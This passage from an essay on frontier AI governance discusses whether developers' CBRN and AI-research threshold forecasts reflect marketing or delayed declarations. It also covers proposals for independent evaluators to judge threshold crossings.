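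Unpublished government work may be more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute saying that, in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is difficult to weigh against Hong's trial without the size of the effect or a comparison group.

Newer trials have not settled the matter. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon staff and outside specialists had non-experts write attack plans with and without a model, and confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial with no statistically significant result, and the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. No published trial appears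 to repeat Hong's with models from 2026.

Opus 4 had probably not crossed CBRN-3, and o3 had probably not crossed High by much, if at all. Applying the safeguards was still reasonable, because Anthropic could not rule out from its own tests in May 2025 that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Hong's results came out nine months after Opus 4's release.

### Marketing or delay

Critics and regulators' allies disagree about which way a developer's interests push it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that the companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*,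 the financial analyst Harrison Rolfes described safety as a way for the top companies to keep competitors out of their market.

These criticisms date from 2026 and are about self-improving AI and proposals for a slowdown. Applying them to the threshold forecasts of 2025 would require a further argument. Those forecasts mostly appeared deep inside system cards.

Commercial pressure could also make a company avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Safeguards use computing power and block some harmless requests, and reaching OpenAI's Critical level can halt development. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they see little reason to exempt AI.

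A company that wants attention will confirm its warning as soon as it can. A company that wants to avoid the costs of crossing a threshold will wait until its safeguards are ready, but a forecast without a deadline will still come true. Because the forecast comes true in both cases, the timing and strength of the company's declaration that a model has crossed the threshold are more revealing.

| What happened | If warnings are marketing | If companies delay declarations |
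|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released several models below High between each forecast and its hit | Surprising | Expected |
| In all three hits, the company said it had not established a crossing | Surprising | Expected |
| Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex a model that "hits 'high'", without the caveat | Expected | Surprising |
| Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 and reworded CB-2 before finding that any model had reached them | Surprising | Expected |
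| Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met while preparing to sell shares | Expected | Surprising, unless it felt legally obliged to disclose |

The pattern fits a motive to delay somewhat better than a marketing motive, especially at the higher levels, where declaring that a model has crossed the threshold costs the developer more. But staff who were honestly unsure would also have cleared some models and hedged about others, so the first two rows do not show that commercial pressure affected the decisions. Marketing explains the public statements of 2026 better than it explains the forecasts of 2025. A company may also have both motives, enjoying the attention a warning brings while putting off the declaration that would cost it money.

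### Letting someone else decide

Newman and colleagues proposed in June 2025 that governments, universities and civil society groups help set the thresholds and warn when models approach them. They doubt that industry bodies can do this independently, because these bodies get nearly all their funding from the leading developers.

Righetti proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several companies' models. Developers would pool the money, or government institutes would run the trials. A trial for every release is unrealistic, because Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Regular trials could still show whether the quick tests that companies use between trials are informative. Righetti limits the proposal to models that a company can withdraw or protect better after release, which excludes models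 whose weights anyone can download.

Gupta and colleagues suggest writing down in advance who counts as a non-expert, what the attack must involve and how large an improvement must be to count. This would make it harder for a company to change its standard of proof between models, as OpenAI did between o3 and ChatGPT agent.

Despite these proposals, developers still decide whether their models have crossed a threshold. The UK institute has studied more than 30 systems, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that companies submit voluntarily, but neither rules on companies' thresholds. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US centre and now works for the evaluator Transluce, told the Associated Press that it was unclear what this would involve. The companies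 were choosing their own evaluators and setting the terms of the audits, and there were no common testing standards. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn came closest to the idea, but Anthropic kept the final decision and control over what METR could publish.

An outside evaluator would have no stake in the forecast being right or in selling the model, which would answer much of the sceptic's argument. But it would still face the same inconclusive tests. If its rules required it to treat every doubtful model as over the threshold, its decisions to activate safeguards would show almost as little as a developer's about whether a model had really crossed it. It would need to be able to report "we cannot tell" as a separate verdict, while still requiring the safeguards.
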